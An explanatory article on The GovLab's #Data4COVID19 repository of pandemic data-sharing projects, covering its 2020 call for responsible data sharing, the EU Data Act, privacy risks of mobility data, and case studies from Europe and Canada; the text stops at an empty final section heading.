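# The GovLab's #Data4COVID19 repository of pandemic data collaboratives

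## What The GovLab called for in March 2020

The #Data4COVID19 repository is a public list of projects in which companies and other organizations opened their data to outsiders to help against COVID-19. The GovLab, a research center at New York University, started the list in March 2020 alongside *Call for Action* (2020), a statement on how to share data responsibly in a pandemic. The statement, dated 16 March, lists seven steps, and The GovLab invited people to sign it. Stefaan Verhulst, whom the World Economic Forum lists as The GovLab's co-founder and chief research and development officer, was the contact for signatories and wrote a longer explanation of the steps.

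Data reuse means using data for a purpose other than its original one. A phone company logs which mast each handset connects to so that it can route calls and send bills. An epidemiologist who uses those logs to estimate how many people travel between two towns is reusing them. A data collaborative is a partnership that makes such reuse possible across organizations. Two weeks before the call, *Wanted* (Verhulst, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2020) defined it as an arrangement in which one party makes its data or data expertise accessible to outsiders, such as academics or statistical offices, who work in the public interest. A data steward is a person or team inside an organization with the authority to start and coordinate such partnerships and the duty to prevent harm from them.

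Telecommunications companies had shared data during epidemics before COVID-19. Verhulst's *The potential of Data Collaboratives for COVID19* cites Orange, whose data supported the response to Ebola in Africa, and Telefónica, whose data was used against swine flu in Mexico. The article covers both in a single sentence and doesn't say what health officials did differently as a result. The cases are good evidence that phone companies can share data in an epidemic, but much weaker evidence that the sharing helped.

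### The argument

The call was based on the premise that aggregated and anonymized data from phone networks, social media and satellites can improve the traditional models for tracking disease. Much of that data belongs to companies, while the people who could use it work in health ministries, universities and charities. The Living Library's *Toward Building The Data Infrastructure And Ecosystem We Need To Tackle Pandemics* reproduces the call's opening text, which describes supply and demand as widely dispersed and "often poorly matched". The signatories said that researchers never get much of the data they need, and that much of the data organizations release goes unused.

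Verhulst added some causes. Small nonprofits lack data expertise. Laws conflict between jurisdictions, and organizations often misunderstand them. Would-be users cannot find a released dataset, or they find that its quality is poor. The partnerships that do form tend not to last, and he quoted a European expert group that had found them to be "still largely isolated, short-term collaborations". Each new crisis therefore begins with new negotiations, and people die because of the delay.

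This diagnosis assumes that the useful data already exists and that institutions lack the people, rules and money to move it. That is plausible for some questions but not for all. For example, Verhulst cited an article in the health news outlet Stat that called the outbreak a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco", but the missing evidence in that passage was the number of people infected. Phone records show how people move, but counting infections takes tests, so matching phone companies with health ministries would not have supplied that number.

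The seven steps came mainly from the expert group that Verhulst quoted, the High-Level Expert Group on Business-to-Government Data Sharing. The European Commission set it up as an independent body in November 2018, and its mandate ended in December 2019. The GovLab based the call on the group's final report, *Towards a European strategy on business-to-government data sharing for the public interest* (2020), as well as on its own work and that of partners such as the World Economic Forum and the Open Data Institute. The call therefore applied a program designed for ordinary times to an emergency. Verhulst was a member of the group, so its agreement with him is not independent support.

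Almost 300 people had signed by the time Verhulst published his explanation. Signing was separate from taking part, since The GovLab asked signatories whether they also wanted to join the next steps. The number measures support for the idea and is little indication of how much data anyone was ready to share.

### The seven steps

Verhulst wanted policymakers and others to take all seven steps immediately. In his fuller version they run as follows.

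1. Governance framework. Public bodies, companies and civil society should work out laws, regulations and norms for reusing privately held data in the public interest. These should include reuse agreements, transparency requirements and ethical councils, and should define the duty of care that comes with access to data in an emergency.
2. Capacity. Policymakers and others should invest in training, including for lawmakers and civil servants. They should also draw up a list of priority questions and ways to measure impact, because organizations often release data with no clear use in mind.
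3. Data stewards. Companies, public bodies and civil society organizations should each create the post of chief data steward. The steward looks for data worth sharing, protects what is sensitive, and checks that somebody acts on the findings.
4. A network of stewards. Organizations in all sectors should connect their stewards in a community of practice, and should publish its mission, its participants and its criteria for joining.
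5. Citizens. Governments and companies should give people simple ways to donate data and explain how they will use and protect it. Citizens should be able to help create data collaboratives for purposes of their own choice. (The GovLab later took up the question of public consent in a deliberation called the Data Assembly.)
6. Funding. Funders should pay for data systems with future crises in mind and avoid heavy procurement rules. They should approve eligible recipients in advance, so that money can move in the first weeks of an emergency. Companies that share data should get public recognition.
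7. Technology. Data scientists and researchers, with support from governments and foundations, should develop tools for sharing at scale, beginning with privacy protection, security and control over who has access.

Most of the other steps depend on the third, because stewards would do the daily work those steps require. Verhulst and colleagues wrote that having stewards stood out as the most important factor in success across the hundreds of data collaboratives they had analyzed. Their announcement gives no success rates for organizations with and without stewards, so it does not show how large the difference was, or whether the organizations that appointed stewards were already good at sharing.

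They also distinguished the steward's role from those of the chief privacy officer and the chief security officer. The steward's work includes privacy and security, but its goal is to get data used. The job includes vetting partners, winning approval from colleagues, auditing the value and risk of all the data the organization holds, presenting results in public, and finding money to keep projects going. Giving all of this to one person or team creates a tension, because a steward whose standing depends on successful partnerships has a motive to underrate the risks of the next one. The ethical councils in the first step seem like the natural check on this.

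Most of the steps, such as training a civil service or building a profession, take longer than the first weeks of an outbreak, and Verhulst wrote that they were no "silver bullets". The early follow-up was correspondingly modest. The GovLab and its partners released a checklist for negotiating data sharing agreements. *New Tool to Establish Responsible Data Collaboratives in the Time of COVID-19* describes the checklist as an aid to understanding the legal issues and states that it is not legal advice. About three months after the call, The GovLab's *Announcing a New Hub Around Data4COVID19* introduced a website that gathered its projects for carrying out the steps.

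### Governance and the EU Data Act

The European Union has since gone further than a governance checklist. Its Data Act, a December 2023 regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025, gives public bodies a right to demand data from companies in a public emergency. The act is probably connected to The GovLab's circle through the expert group, whose recommendations fed into the European strategy for data, according to the European Commission.

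Chapter V of the act, published on EUR-Lex, sets out the procedure. A public body must first show that it needs the data to respond to a public emergency and cannot get equivalent data in time by other means. The preamble, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives public health emergencies as the first example and requires that an authority has formally determined or declared the emergency. The body must then send the company a written request that specifies the data, the purpose and the period of use, and justifies the choice of company. The request must be proportionate and cover only data the company already controls, which matches Verhulst's condition that a governance framework should not oblige companies to collect new data.

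The company has five working days to refuse or ask for changes. It can do so if it does not control the data, if the request fails the legal conditions, or if another public body has already requested similar data for the same purpose and has not reported erasing it. A national authority handles disputes. Companies larger than a small enterprise must supply emergency data free of charge, though they can ask for public acknowledgement. The public body must erase the data once it no longer needs it. Until then, it can share the data with researchers who work on a not-for-profit basis or in a recognized public-interest mission.

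Public bodies can also request data outside emergencies, but within much narrower limits. They can request only non-personal data, for a specific task that the law assigns to them, such as producing official statistics. They must normally have tried every other way to get the data first, including offering to buy it at market rates. Small firms are exempt. The act does not cover voluntary partnerships of the kind The GovLab promoted, which can continue as before.

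This second route may soon close. On 20 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, traces the package's progress up to June in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its compromise text of 29 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would narrow the whole chapter from "exceptional need" to "public emergencies", because the Council considers the present obligations on businesses broad and ambiguous. Public bodies could demand data during a declared emergency and, afterwards, to support recovery. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, concluded that routine statistical work would no longer qualify.

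None of this is law yet, and the original rules of the Data Act still apply as of early December 2026. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February. The two institutions will negotiate only after that.

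A month after the Commission published its proposal, Verhulst opposed the change in *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, arguing that it would reduce the act to an "emergency button" and depart from the expert group's advice, which had favored permanent structures for sharing. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) raised a different objection, that limiting access to emergencies could make the mechanism useless for public purposes outside a crisis while leaving officials room to stretch the meaning of "emergency". A June draft opinion from a European Parliament committee (European Parliament, 2026) would keep some access outside emergencies, for clearly defined public purposes and with safeguards.

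In a pandemic like the one of 2020, the amendment would probably change little once an authority had declared the emergency, since a health ministry could still demand phone data. Before an emergency, however, a statistical office that wanted to build and test a model of population movement would have no claim under the act to data that companies refused to sell, and would depend on their goodwill. The call was meant to solve a similar problem, but the existing route is so hard to use that losing it may make little practical difference.

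### Privacy

Sharing data in an emergency can erode privacy. A company's customers gave it their data in exchange for a service and had no say in the new use. Officials in a hurry may ask for more data than they need, and an arrangement that begins in a crisis can continue after the crisis ends. Verhulst said that sharing must never become "a pretext for privacy violations". He would allow only "aggregated and anonymized data" to be reused, under strict rules, and would make data stewards responsible for enforcing this limit inside each organization.

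How good this answer is depends on what the two adjectives mean in practice. Anonymization alone is weak protection for location data. Suppose a phone company deletes the names and numbers from its records but keeps the path of each handset. A handset's location at night is usually a home, and its location on weekdays is often a workplace. Someone who knows where a neighbor lives and works can sometimes pick out the neighbor's path, and then see every clinic or church on it.

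Aggregation is a stronger protection, because a count of trips between two districts contains no individual paths. But it weakens as the groups shrink. If only one person travelled from a village to the city on a given day, the count for that day describes that person. Data holders can suppress small counts or merge districts, but this removes the local detail that an epidemiologist may want most. Verhulst's article sets no minimum group size and leaves such choices to the governance framework. The reply therefore works as a principle, but it needs numbers before anyone could check a project against it.

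The Data Act is also more permissive than the call. If a public body shows that non-personal data is not enough to deal with an emergency, it can request personal data in pseudonymized form, meaning the company replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes. The company must fully anonymize the data unless the request cannot be met that way, and the public body must notify the data protection authority. Each pseudonymized record still describes one person, and Rudl notes that it is usually possible to identify individuals from such data. European law therefore permits, in an emergency, a kind of sharing that Verhulst had ruled out in 2020. The ban on new collection does not prevent this sharing, because a phone company that already logs its customers' movements has all the data it would need.

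## What the repository listed and what a list can show

The #Data4COVID19 list began as a Google document that anyone could edit. The GovLab's staff searched for projects, took suggestions from outsiders and curated the result. They called it a living repository, a public list that curators keep adding to. Carey (2020) reported in *The GovLab launches coronavirus resource database* that Verhulst wanted to identify the main actors and find out how they could work together to avoid duplicating each other's projects.

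The document had three parts: ongoing projects, data challenges, and requests for data and expertise. A data challenge is a competition or call for proposals that invites people to find new uses for data. The requests came from organizations with a question and too little data to answer it. For example, the National Emergencies Trust, which coordinates charitable funding in British emergencies, wanted datasets that would show where in the country social need was likely to be greatest.

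Most project entries follow the same template, with a start date, a region, a description of a few sentences, the participants and a contact. The template has no field for safeguards, who could access the data, or what the project achieved, which limits what readers can learn from the list, however long it is.

By autumn 2020 the document had become "increasingly unwieldy", according to Zahuranec's *Announcing the New Data4COVID19 Repository*. The GovLab replaced it with a searchable site, where visitors could filter projects by region, topic, pandemic phase and the size of the community served. The old document is still online, marked as archived, with a link to the newer site.

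### Size and coverage

Carey counted over 130 submissions on 9 April 2020. About a week later, Zahuranec and Verhulst put the total at over 160. The GovLab reported over 230 for March to December 2020, and its 2022 review of what the projects achieved drew on almost 300. The GovLab also made a separate list of 51 mobility projects.

These figures do not rise steadily over time. The archived document's latest project entries date from September 2020, and its table of contents already lists 315 ongoing projects, plus 28 challenges and 15 requests. Duplicates explain some of the difference between 315 and the later figure of 230. Austria's Stopp Corona app appears twice, and so does a French algorithm for checking symptoms. But it would take 85 duplicates to explain all of it. The later totals probably leave out whole kinds of entry, since the figure of 230 covered cases in which policymakers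 had used data.

Counting the titles of ongoing projects by region gives the following.

| Region | Ongoing projects |
|---|---|
| Global | 113 |
| North America | 80 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 68 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 19 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 |
| South Asia | 3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 |

Excluding global projects, North America and the Europe and Central Asia region account for almost three quarters of the entries. The only entry from the Middle East and North Africa is an Israeli contact-tracing app. India has two entries, the same number as Belgium.

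The list does not show that India did as little with pandemic data as Belgium. The GovLab worked in English from New York and relied partly on suggestions from people who had heard of the list, so it may have missed more projects in some countries than in others. Richer countries may also have had more data to share. It is not possible to tell from the entries alone how much each of these explains the differences between countries.

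The GovLab sorted the projects into nine focus areas. The examples below are entries that seem to fit each one.

| Focus area | An example from the list |
|---|---|
| Risk factors and spread of the disease | Microsoft Research, University College London and Public Health England compared Bing searches for symptoms with later case numbers |
| Treatments | Dompé, an Italian drug company, and 18 research institutions used a supercomputer to look for promising drugs |
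| Supplies | South Korean agencies published data on each vendor's stock of masks |
| Compliance with distancing and similar measures | InLoco, a Brazilian start-up, used location data from 60 million devices to estimate how many people stayed home |
| Public perceptions and behavior | Citibeats and NTT Data sorted Japanese tweets by topic of concern |
| Accountability and human rights | Open Knowledge Brazil scored Brazilian states on the quality of their COVID-19 data |
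| Misinformation | EURECOM and Cornell University built a tool that checks statistical claims about the virus |
| Poverty and food insecurity | The Inter-American Dialogue combined surveys with data from remittance companies to study migrants in the United States |
| Trade and business survival | MarineTraffic used ships' tracking signals to measure the pandemic's effect on trade |

The arrangements for sharing data varied as much as the topics. Researchers built OpenSAFELY, a platform for analyzing health records, on behalf of NHS England. It covered 40 percent of patients in England, whose records stayed in the data center that already held them. The researchers used it to identify which groups were most at risk of dying from COVID-19. In the NYC Recovery Data Partnership, companies such as LinkedIn and Foursquare offered data that New York City agencies could request. Staff judged each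 proposed use with outside advice on privacy and fairness.

Other entries involved no personal data. For the CORD-19 challenge, a coalition of public and academic institutions released a database of 45,000 scholarly articles on coronaviruses. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, hosted it, and projects that met the criteria won $1,000 each.

All of these fit The GovLab's definition of a data collaborative, since each opened data or expertise to outsiders. Many other entries do not. Splunk, a software company, put official case counts on a map, and Yahoo made a similar dashboard. Djinn Sensor sells a device that monitors indoor air. Projects like these gave nobody access to previously closed data. Counting them as contributions of expertise would make almost any website about the pandemic a data collaborative. The total number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many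 organizations opened their data.

### TraceTogether and other government projects

Singapore's TraceTogether app shows how much a fair description could leave out. According to The GovLab's entry, the app used short-range Bluetooth to record when two users came near each other. If either user had or might have COVID-19, contact tracers could retrieve the records from that person's phone, "pending their permission". The participants were all government bodies or programs.

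Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, gave a similar assurance in June 2020, saying the data was purely for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Singapore's parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. The next day Balakrishnan told parliament that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance, and that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation.

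On 2 February 2021 parliament passed a law that still let police use contact-tracing data but limited that use to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism and kidnapping. The law also set penalties for officials who misused the data.

The police reused data in the plain sense of the term, and a user's permission is weak protection if another law can override it. The GovLab's staff could not have known of the announcement when they wrote the entry. But the police power already existed, and a template with a field for authorities that could compel access might have led someone to look it up.

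Contact tracing also cannot work with the "aggregated and anonymized data" to which Verhulst wanted to limit reuse, since its purpose is to find particular people. He set that limit for data that companies already held, so it does not apply to an app that collects new data. His main safeguard therefore did not cover one of the most sensitive kinds of project on the list, and the archived document includes about a dozen contact-tracing apps and systems.

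England's pandemic data platform appears in the list twice, so anyone counting entries would count it as two projects. According to one entry, the United Kingdom commissioned NHS England and the health service's technology unit to create a data platform that would help health organizations coordinate their response. Palantir, an American data analysis company, supplies software, with help from Microsoft, Google and the London firm Faculty. The other entry lists Amazon instead of Google and describes a plan to predict where the health service would need supplies, partly from data on its 111 helpline.

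Neither entry covers the contracts, which became the center of the dispute. Health service officials said in March 2020 that the data would stay under their control and that the companies would have to return or destroy it after the emergency. Critics objected that Palantir, known for its work with intelligence agencies, had gained a role in handling health data without public scrutiny. The news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue, and the government released the contracts in June 2020. After a lawsuit over another Palantir contract, the government agreed in 2021 to consult the public before extending the company's work beyond the pandemic.

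The entry for Alerta Guate, an app the Guatemalan government developed in coordination with Israel's government and Google, is less detailed. Users could read official advice and see the number of people infected or in quarantine. The entry omits what the app collected about its users, which readers would need to know to judge its effect on privacy. The contact address, apparently copied by mistake, is that of Thrive Health, a Canadian company that worked on British Columbia's COVID-19 app.

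### The disclaimer

The GovLab did not claim to have checked any of this, though its earlier wording was somewhat stronger. The Living Library's *Data Collaboratives in Response to COVID19* reproduces an introduction in which the list "aims to include" projects committed to privacy, data responsibility and the well-being of users. In the archived document, The GovLab only invites people to share such projects. It adds that inclusion is not an endorsement and does not confirm that a project succeeded "in meeting these goals". Those goals concern responsible conduct, and The GovLab gives no assurance in the document about whether a project helped against the virus.

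Other organizations took the same approach. Paic (2020), in *Open science initiatives related to the COVID-19 pandemic*, presented a crowd-sourced list with a warning that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, had not vetted it. The Open Government Partnership's *Collecting Open Government Approaches to COVID-19* included a similar warning. Dozens of projects were starting every week, so a small staff had to choose between publishing quickly and checking entries. An unvetted list with a warning in April 2020 was arguably more useful than a vetted list in December.

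The disclaimer is a less convincing answer to the problem of safeguards. The GovLab published the list as part of a campaign for responsible data sharing, so readers could easily take the entries as models. The GovLab could have asked each project to describe its privacy protections without vouching for the answers, and readers would have learned something even from the answers left blank.

### Supply and demand

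Within weeks, Zahuranec and Verhulst of The GovLab questioned how many of the projects on its list were useful to decision-makers. They wrote that many took "a data supply-side approach", meaning that organizations started from the data they had when they should have asked what people managing the crisis wanted to know.

They gave no figures, but the archived document contains good examples. Researchers at MIT, *The New York Times* and the news site FiveThirtyEight all used data from Cuebiq, a location data company, to study how much Americans had reduced their movements. *The Washington Post* studied much the same thing with data from another company, SafeGraph. Unacast, a third company, gave states and counties letter grades based on its own data. Some repetition is useful because researchers can check analyses of different companies' data against each other. Analyses of the same company's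 data share its gaps, such as people who don't own a smartphone. All of these analyses give only indirect help to a hospital manager who needs to know when the beds will run out.

The GovLab mapped 12 topics on which the response to COVID-19 needed data and analysis, some of them outside public health. The Living Library posted the announcement of the map on 16 April 2020, a month after the call. The map follows from the call's second step, which asked for a list of priority questions. Sorting the repository's projects by the 12 topics would also test the repository by showing which needs nobody was working on.

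The GovLab compiled the map itself, using what it calls a rapid-research methodology. Officials might have chosen different topics, and the map's usefulness depends on how well it matches their needs. The NYC Recovery Data Partnership, which started in July, addressed this more directly by having city agencies request data for particular uses, though they could choose only from what the partners had offered.

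### The list as evidence

The list is most reliable on the variety of projects and when they began. Many began in March and April 2020, and Zahuranec noted that announcements slowed after the early days of the crisis but did not stop. Some projects are much older. HealthMap, which tracks outbreaks through news and social media, began in 2006, and GISAID, which laboratories use to share virus sequences, began in 2008. German and Nigerian institutions created SORMAS, an outbreak management system, during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and health agencies in Nigeria and Ghana later added a COVID-19 module to it.

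These older projects complicate the call's claim that data partnerships tend not to last, since at least some lasted long enough to be ready in 2020. But they are on the list because they survived, and the list omits the ones that dissolved after Ebola or swine flu, so the two groups can't be compared.

The entries are fairly informative about who took part. At least seven list Cuebiq as a participant, which suggests that a few suppliers contributed to many apparently separate projects. The details need checking, though, because the entry for an analysis by the Spanish bank BBVA lists as participants a group of American economists who belong to a different entry.

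Not all the projects listed under "ongoing projects" were clearly under way. Cuebiq "proposes" to make its data available to researchers. An Australian mapping tool was still being planned. The organizers of an Italian mobility map planned to keep it up until 31 May 2020 and then decide whether to continue. The archived document has entries from September but does not record their decision. ICODA, an international alliance for sharing COVID-19 data, described the same difficulty in *Landscape mapping Nov 2020* (2020). It found more than 200 data initiatives and warned that it was hard "to distinguish between promise and action".

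Nobody can calculate a success rate from such a list. Organizations announce launches more often than closures, so failed projects either never appear or stay listed as if they were still active. Some entries report findings, such as a 70 percent fall in foot traffic in Los Angeles between March and April, but to know whether that project worked, one would also need to know what the city did differently because of it.

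The list is also a poor guide to how common pandemic data sharing was. When it had just over 130 submissions, a separate database run by the city network Metropolis and a partner had 199 responses from 58 cities, according to Carey, though it covered city policies of all kinds. Comparing two lists could in principle give an estimate of the total. If one list has *a* projects, another has *b*, and *m* appear on both, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, hypothetical lists of 300 and 200 projects that shared 40 would imply a total of about 1,500. The method assumes that both lists use the same definition and that being on one list doesn't make a project more likely to be on the other. Well-publicized projects in English would probably be on both, which would make the estimate too low.

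The list's use is easiest to confirm in research, where it supplied the cases for the 2022 review and the contacts for a survey of people who ran data challenges. Both studies lean toward North America and Europe because the list does. Researchers connected with The GovLab have said that New York City's government, the French Development Agency and the International Organization for Migration used the list to inform investments and data projects. They did not identify a decision that it changed, and the claim would be stronger if it came from the three institutions. Harvard's Belfer Center also included the list in a collection of pandemic resources, which shows that people knew of it.

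## Case studies of mobility data partnerships

The GovLab wrote case studies, not just short list entries, for projects that used mobility data. This data records where devices are and how they move. Epidemiologists use it as a proxy for the movement of people, because the virus spreads when people meet and nobody can count those meetings directly.

### Kinds of mobility data

*Mobile phone data for informing public health actions across the COVID-19 pandemic* (Oliver, Lepri and colleagues, 2020) describes the three main kinds of mobility data, which differ in what creates a record and how precisely it locates the phone.

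| Kind | What creates a record | Precision | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call records | A call or text message | The area around a mast | Shows a person's regular places |
| Internet connection records | Apps and the network exchanging data, even in the background | The area around a mast, but with many more records | Can form a nearly continuous trail |
| Smartphone app location data | An app reading the phone's GPS position | Usually several meters | Can show a visit to a particular house or clinic |

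The area covered by a cell tower can range from 100 meters to 70 kilometers across, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023). In rural areas, where coverage areas are larger, a person could visit every shop in town without the data showing any movement.

Even coarse data can identify people. The commissioner's report cites a study of 1.5 million phone company customers in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

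App data also raises a problem of consent. A weather app may ask for a user's location to give a forecast, then sell the location data to an aggregator, which combines it with data from many other apps and sells it again. A health agency that receives the data may have no way of knowing what the user agreed to.

### How the data reaches officials

A typical partnership begins with an agreement that sets out the purpose and who may see the data. The company strips out names and phone numbers and adds up the records on its own servers. The result is often an origin-destination matrix, a table of the number of trips from each area to every other area. The company deletes any count below a minimum. If the minimum is 20, it would keep a count of 340 trips from a town to the city but delete a count of 12 trips from a village.

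Researchers turn the company's table of counts into simpler measures, such as the percentage change in travel since before the pandemic. Officials receive these on a dashboard or in a regular report. The researchers never see the individual records, so they can't check how the company did the counting.

### The GovLab and Cuebiq study

In October 2020 the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, invited proposals for a review of how companies and public bodies had shared mobility data during the pandemic. It wanted to know what had succeeded, what had failed and which decisions the data had made possible. It funded The GovLab and Cuebiq, a location data company, to do the review. They listed 51 projects, chose five for case studies, and published *The Use of Mobility Data for Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* in April 2021.

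Spectus, the name Cuebiq uses in a later account of the study, gives the five cases:

- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used phone data to help governments target their policies.
- The Data Science Institute at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo wrote reports on mobility from phone company data.
- The Greater London Authority produced a mobility report with help from companies.
- Facebook expanded Data for Good, its program for sharing data with researchers and public bodies.
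- Cuebiq worked with the University of Toronto to measure changes in movement and proximity in Canada.

The study could not establish whether these projects worked. The GovLab and Cuebiq wrote in their abstract that few of the projects had published outputs, which made success difficult to assess. The organizations they interviewed considered the data useful and said it had supported their existing decision-making. But these organizations had chosen to work with the data, and there was little public record of a decision that had changed because of it, so the Open Data Institute's question about decisions went largely unanswered.

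Cuebiq's role makes this weakness worse. The company supplies mobility data, co-wrote the assessment of how useful such data is, and was a partner in one of the five cases. The study does warn that careless use of location data can expose people or enable surveillance, and it recommends the data only for narrowly defined questions. But a supplier has little reason to conclude that its product made no difference, and readers had few published results to check the assessment against.

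The nine recommendations largely repeat the seven steps of the 2020 call. They add that companies should set up social responsibility programs for data, and that researchers should gather and publish more evidence. The first addition would leave sharing dependent on corporate goodwill, and companies can stop sharing. For example, a note on the London Datastore's *Google Mobility by Borough* says that Google stopped updating the figures on 15 October 2022.

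### The Joint Research Centre and the mobile operators

On 8 April 2020 the European Commission asked mobile operators for aggregated, anonymized data. A letter of intent listed the permitted purposes, including measuring the effect of lockdowns and feeding epidemiological models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, handled the data. *On the Use of Data from Multiple Mobile Network Operators in Europe*, by the centre's researchers Vespe, Iacus and colleagues (2021), reports that 17 operators were sending data every day within a few months. The data covered 22 EU countries and Norway, arrived a few days late on average, and in most cases went back to February 2020.

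The operators built the origin-destination matrices themselves and sent them in encrypted form to a secure platform, which only a limited number of people could use. The Centre tested early samples to see whether the operators had aggregated the data as agreed and whether the risk of re-identification was reasonably low. This was an improvement on the 2020 call, which had required anonymized data without saying how anyone would check it. However, the Centre was checking its own project, and the article gives no figure for the risk the Centre found.

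The data was hard to compare across countries. The operators were helping for free and in a hurry, so the Commission took whatever they already produced. Some counted a trip when a phone had stayed in a new area for 15 minutes, while others required up to an hour. If someone drives to the next town, shops for half an hour and drives home, an operator with a 15-minute rule counts two trips, and one with a 60-minute rule counts none. Operators also used different areas and minimum counts, and only some scaled their figures up to the whole population.

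The Centre dealt with this by comparing trends over larger areas and ignoring absolute totals. If each operator counts consistently, a 50 percent fall in Portugal should mean something similar to a 50 percent fall in Austria. This is only approximately true, because lockdowns may have reduced short and long trips by different amounts, and the operators' rules capture different mixtures of the two. Comparing larger areas also removed much of the local detail that made the data attractive.

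One product was a map of "mobility functional areas", groups of places that exchange many trips. In Austria, cases in March and April 2020 seemed to follow these areas more closely than district borders. Vespe and colleagues suggested that governments could use the areas' boundaries for restrictions, which might slow the virus at less economic cost. Their evidence for this is a visual comparison of maps, and they name no government that tried it.

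Officials in the Commission, the EU's disease control agency and the member states could see the results on an online platform. The Commission's winter strategy of December 2020 mentioned the platform as a tool for targeting measures better. This mention shows that policymakers in Brussels knew about the work, but not that a member state acted on it. Vespe and colleagues call the initiative a success. All five worked for the Centre, and they consulted the operators and their trade association before publishing scientific results.

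Their highest priority for the next pandemic is a common standard for the operators' data. They expect it to take a long time to draft and even longer to implement, so the work would have to happen between emergencies.

### The COVID-19 Mobility Data Network

Facebook's Data for Good program also supplied the COVID-19 Mobility Data Network, a group of researchers who offered to analyze company data for state and local officials. Data Collaboratives, a GovLab website, lists two location data companies, Cuebiq and Camber Systems, as further suppliers. Members agreed to Facebook's terms for using the data and to the network's own policy. They joined weekly calls, shared code, and had a template for reporting to officials. The network planned to give decision-makers daily updates on how well social distancing was working.

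The network's user study, CrisisReady's *An Overview of the Network*, drew on interviews and emails with over 70 people. It counted more than 150 researchers and 29 teams. Many of the officials didn't know the network by name, only the researcher who helped them. They rarely knew of other governments using the same data. The researchers had weekly calls, but officials had almost nowhere to share their experiences, although many wanted to. Some researchers worked with agencies outside health, such as the national statistics office in the United Kingdom and the transport department in Spain.

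Much of the network seems to have grown from the contacts of one Harvard epidemiologist, Caroline Buckee. This got the work started quickly, but it probably left out places whose officials didn't already know a suitable researcher. The GovLab wanted data stewards to make such partnerships depend less on luck.

This study is more informative about users than the one by The GovLab and Cuebiq because it reached many more people and asked how officials had used the analyses. CrisisReady is also more open about the study's limits. It warns against generalizing because the interviewers chose people partly for convenience, most of the collaborations were American, and over 60 people connected to the network were never contacted. The study is not independent either, since CrisisReady also funded some of Buckee's work.

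Neither study measured outcomes. CrisisReady's *COVID-19 Mobility Data Network* summarizes three longer case studies from Syracuse, New York; Thailand; and Chile, in which teams built dashboards or worked directly with national ministers. Meeting with a minister is closer to the actual decision than building a dashboard, but judging the data's effect would still require knowing what the minister would have done without it.

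### TELUS and the Canadian government

TELUS launched its own Data for Good program in April 2020. The Public Health Agency of Canada used the program to study how people moved, and the Communications Research Centre, a government laboratory, ran the analyses. The five case studies did not include TELUS, and the public dispute about the company began eight months after they came out.

TELUS's platform had strong safeguards. It held records on 9 million devices, with codes in place of phone numbers and other identifiers. Seven government employees could query the individual records but could not copy them. Only aggregated results could leave the platform. Each result had to cover at least 24 hours, an area no smaller than a census subdivision, and at least 20 devices, and TELUS reviewed the results before releasing them.

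The agency also bought app data through BlueDot, a disease-tracking company. BlueDot got it from a Canadian weather company and from Veraset, an American firm that sells movement data. The agency said it had relied on data from just under 14 million Canadians in all.

The privacy commissioner knew about the plans but never examined them. A timeline from the House of Commons of Canada shows that the laboratory and the health agency both contacted the commissioner's office in April 2020. The office offered to review the technical methods for removing identities, but neither TELUS nor the laboratory accepted. The health agency concluded that the data was not personal and that the Privacy Act therefore did not apply. Its privacy staff agreed in September.

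The dispute began in December 2021, when the agency advertised for a supplier of more phone data. After critical media coverage, the commissioner received 12 complaints alleging that the agency had secretly collected data on 33 million devices. In January 2022 the House of Commons ethics committee opened an inquiry. It heard 20 witnesses, according to OpenMedia's *How the federal government failed to protect our mobility data*.

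Daniel Therrien, then the commissioner, told the committee that most TELUS users probably did not know about this use of their data. TELUS's privacy policy mentioned using de-identified data for "the public good" but, according to Therrien's testimony on openparliament.ca, did not explain that this included use by the government. The government pointed to its COVIDTrends website, which showed changes in mobility. Citizen Lab's *Christopher Parsons Delivers Testimony to the Standing Committee on Access to Information* records Parsons's reply that the information had apparently not been on the site until December 2020, months after the data sharing began. Even then, visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the page to find it.

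In May 2022, the committee published *Collection and Use of Mobility Data by the Government of Canada*, which recommended more openness and a modernized privacy law. The commissioner's office finished its own investigation in May 2023. It ruled the complaints "not well-founded" because it saw no serious possibility that anyone could identify a person from the data the agency had collected. But it found that the government had done too little to inform Canadians.

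The agency had broken no rule by saying so little. The Privacy Act doesn't require public bodies to be transparent about data that isn't personal, so they need not tell the public anything about a project if its data is anonymized well enough. This gives agencies a good reason to anonymize data, but it also means people may be surprised when they learn about a project later.

The ruling does not cover whether TELUS and the other suppliers had collected the data lawfully, because the commissioner's office did not investigate that question. The office noted that Veraset did not explain how its sources obtain consent. Its report also describes BlueDot's minimum group size as above 11, a threshold from expert evidence in a court case, but BlueDot's minimum was 5 devices until January 2022, two months before the contract ended.

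Twelve complaints are very few for a program that covered 14 million people, and they don't measure public opinion. Still, a partnership with better privacy protection than many others ended in a parliamentary inquiry, mainly because people found out about it late and from the media. The Joint Research Centre announced its first results in July 2020, and Vespe and colleagues report that the reaction on social media was positive. TELUS had put out a news release about a different research partnership and could easily have done the same for this one.

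### Whether phone data tracks infection

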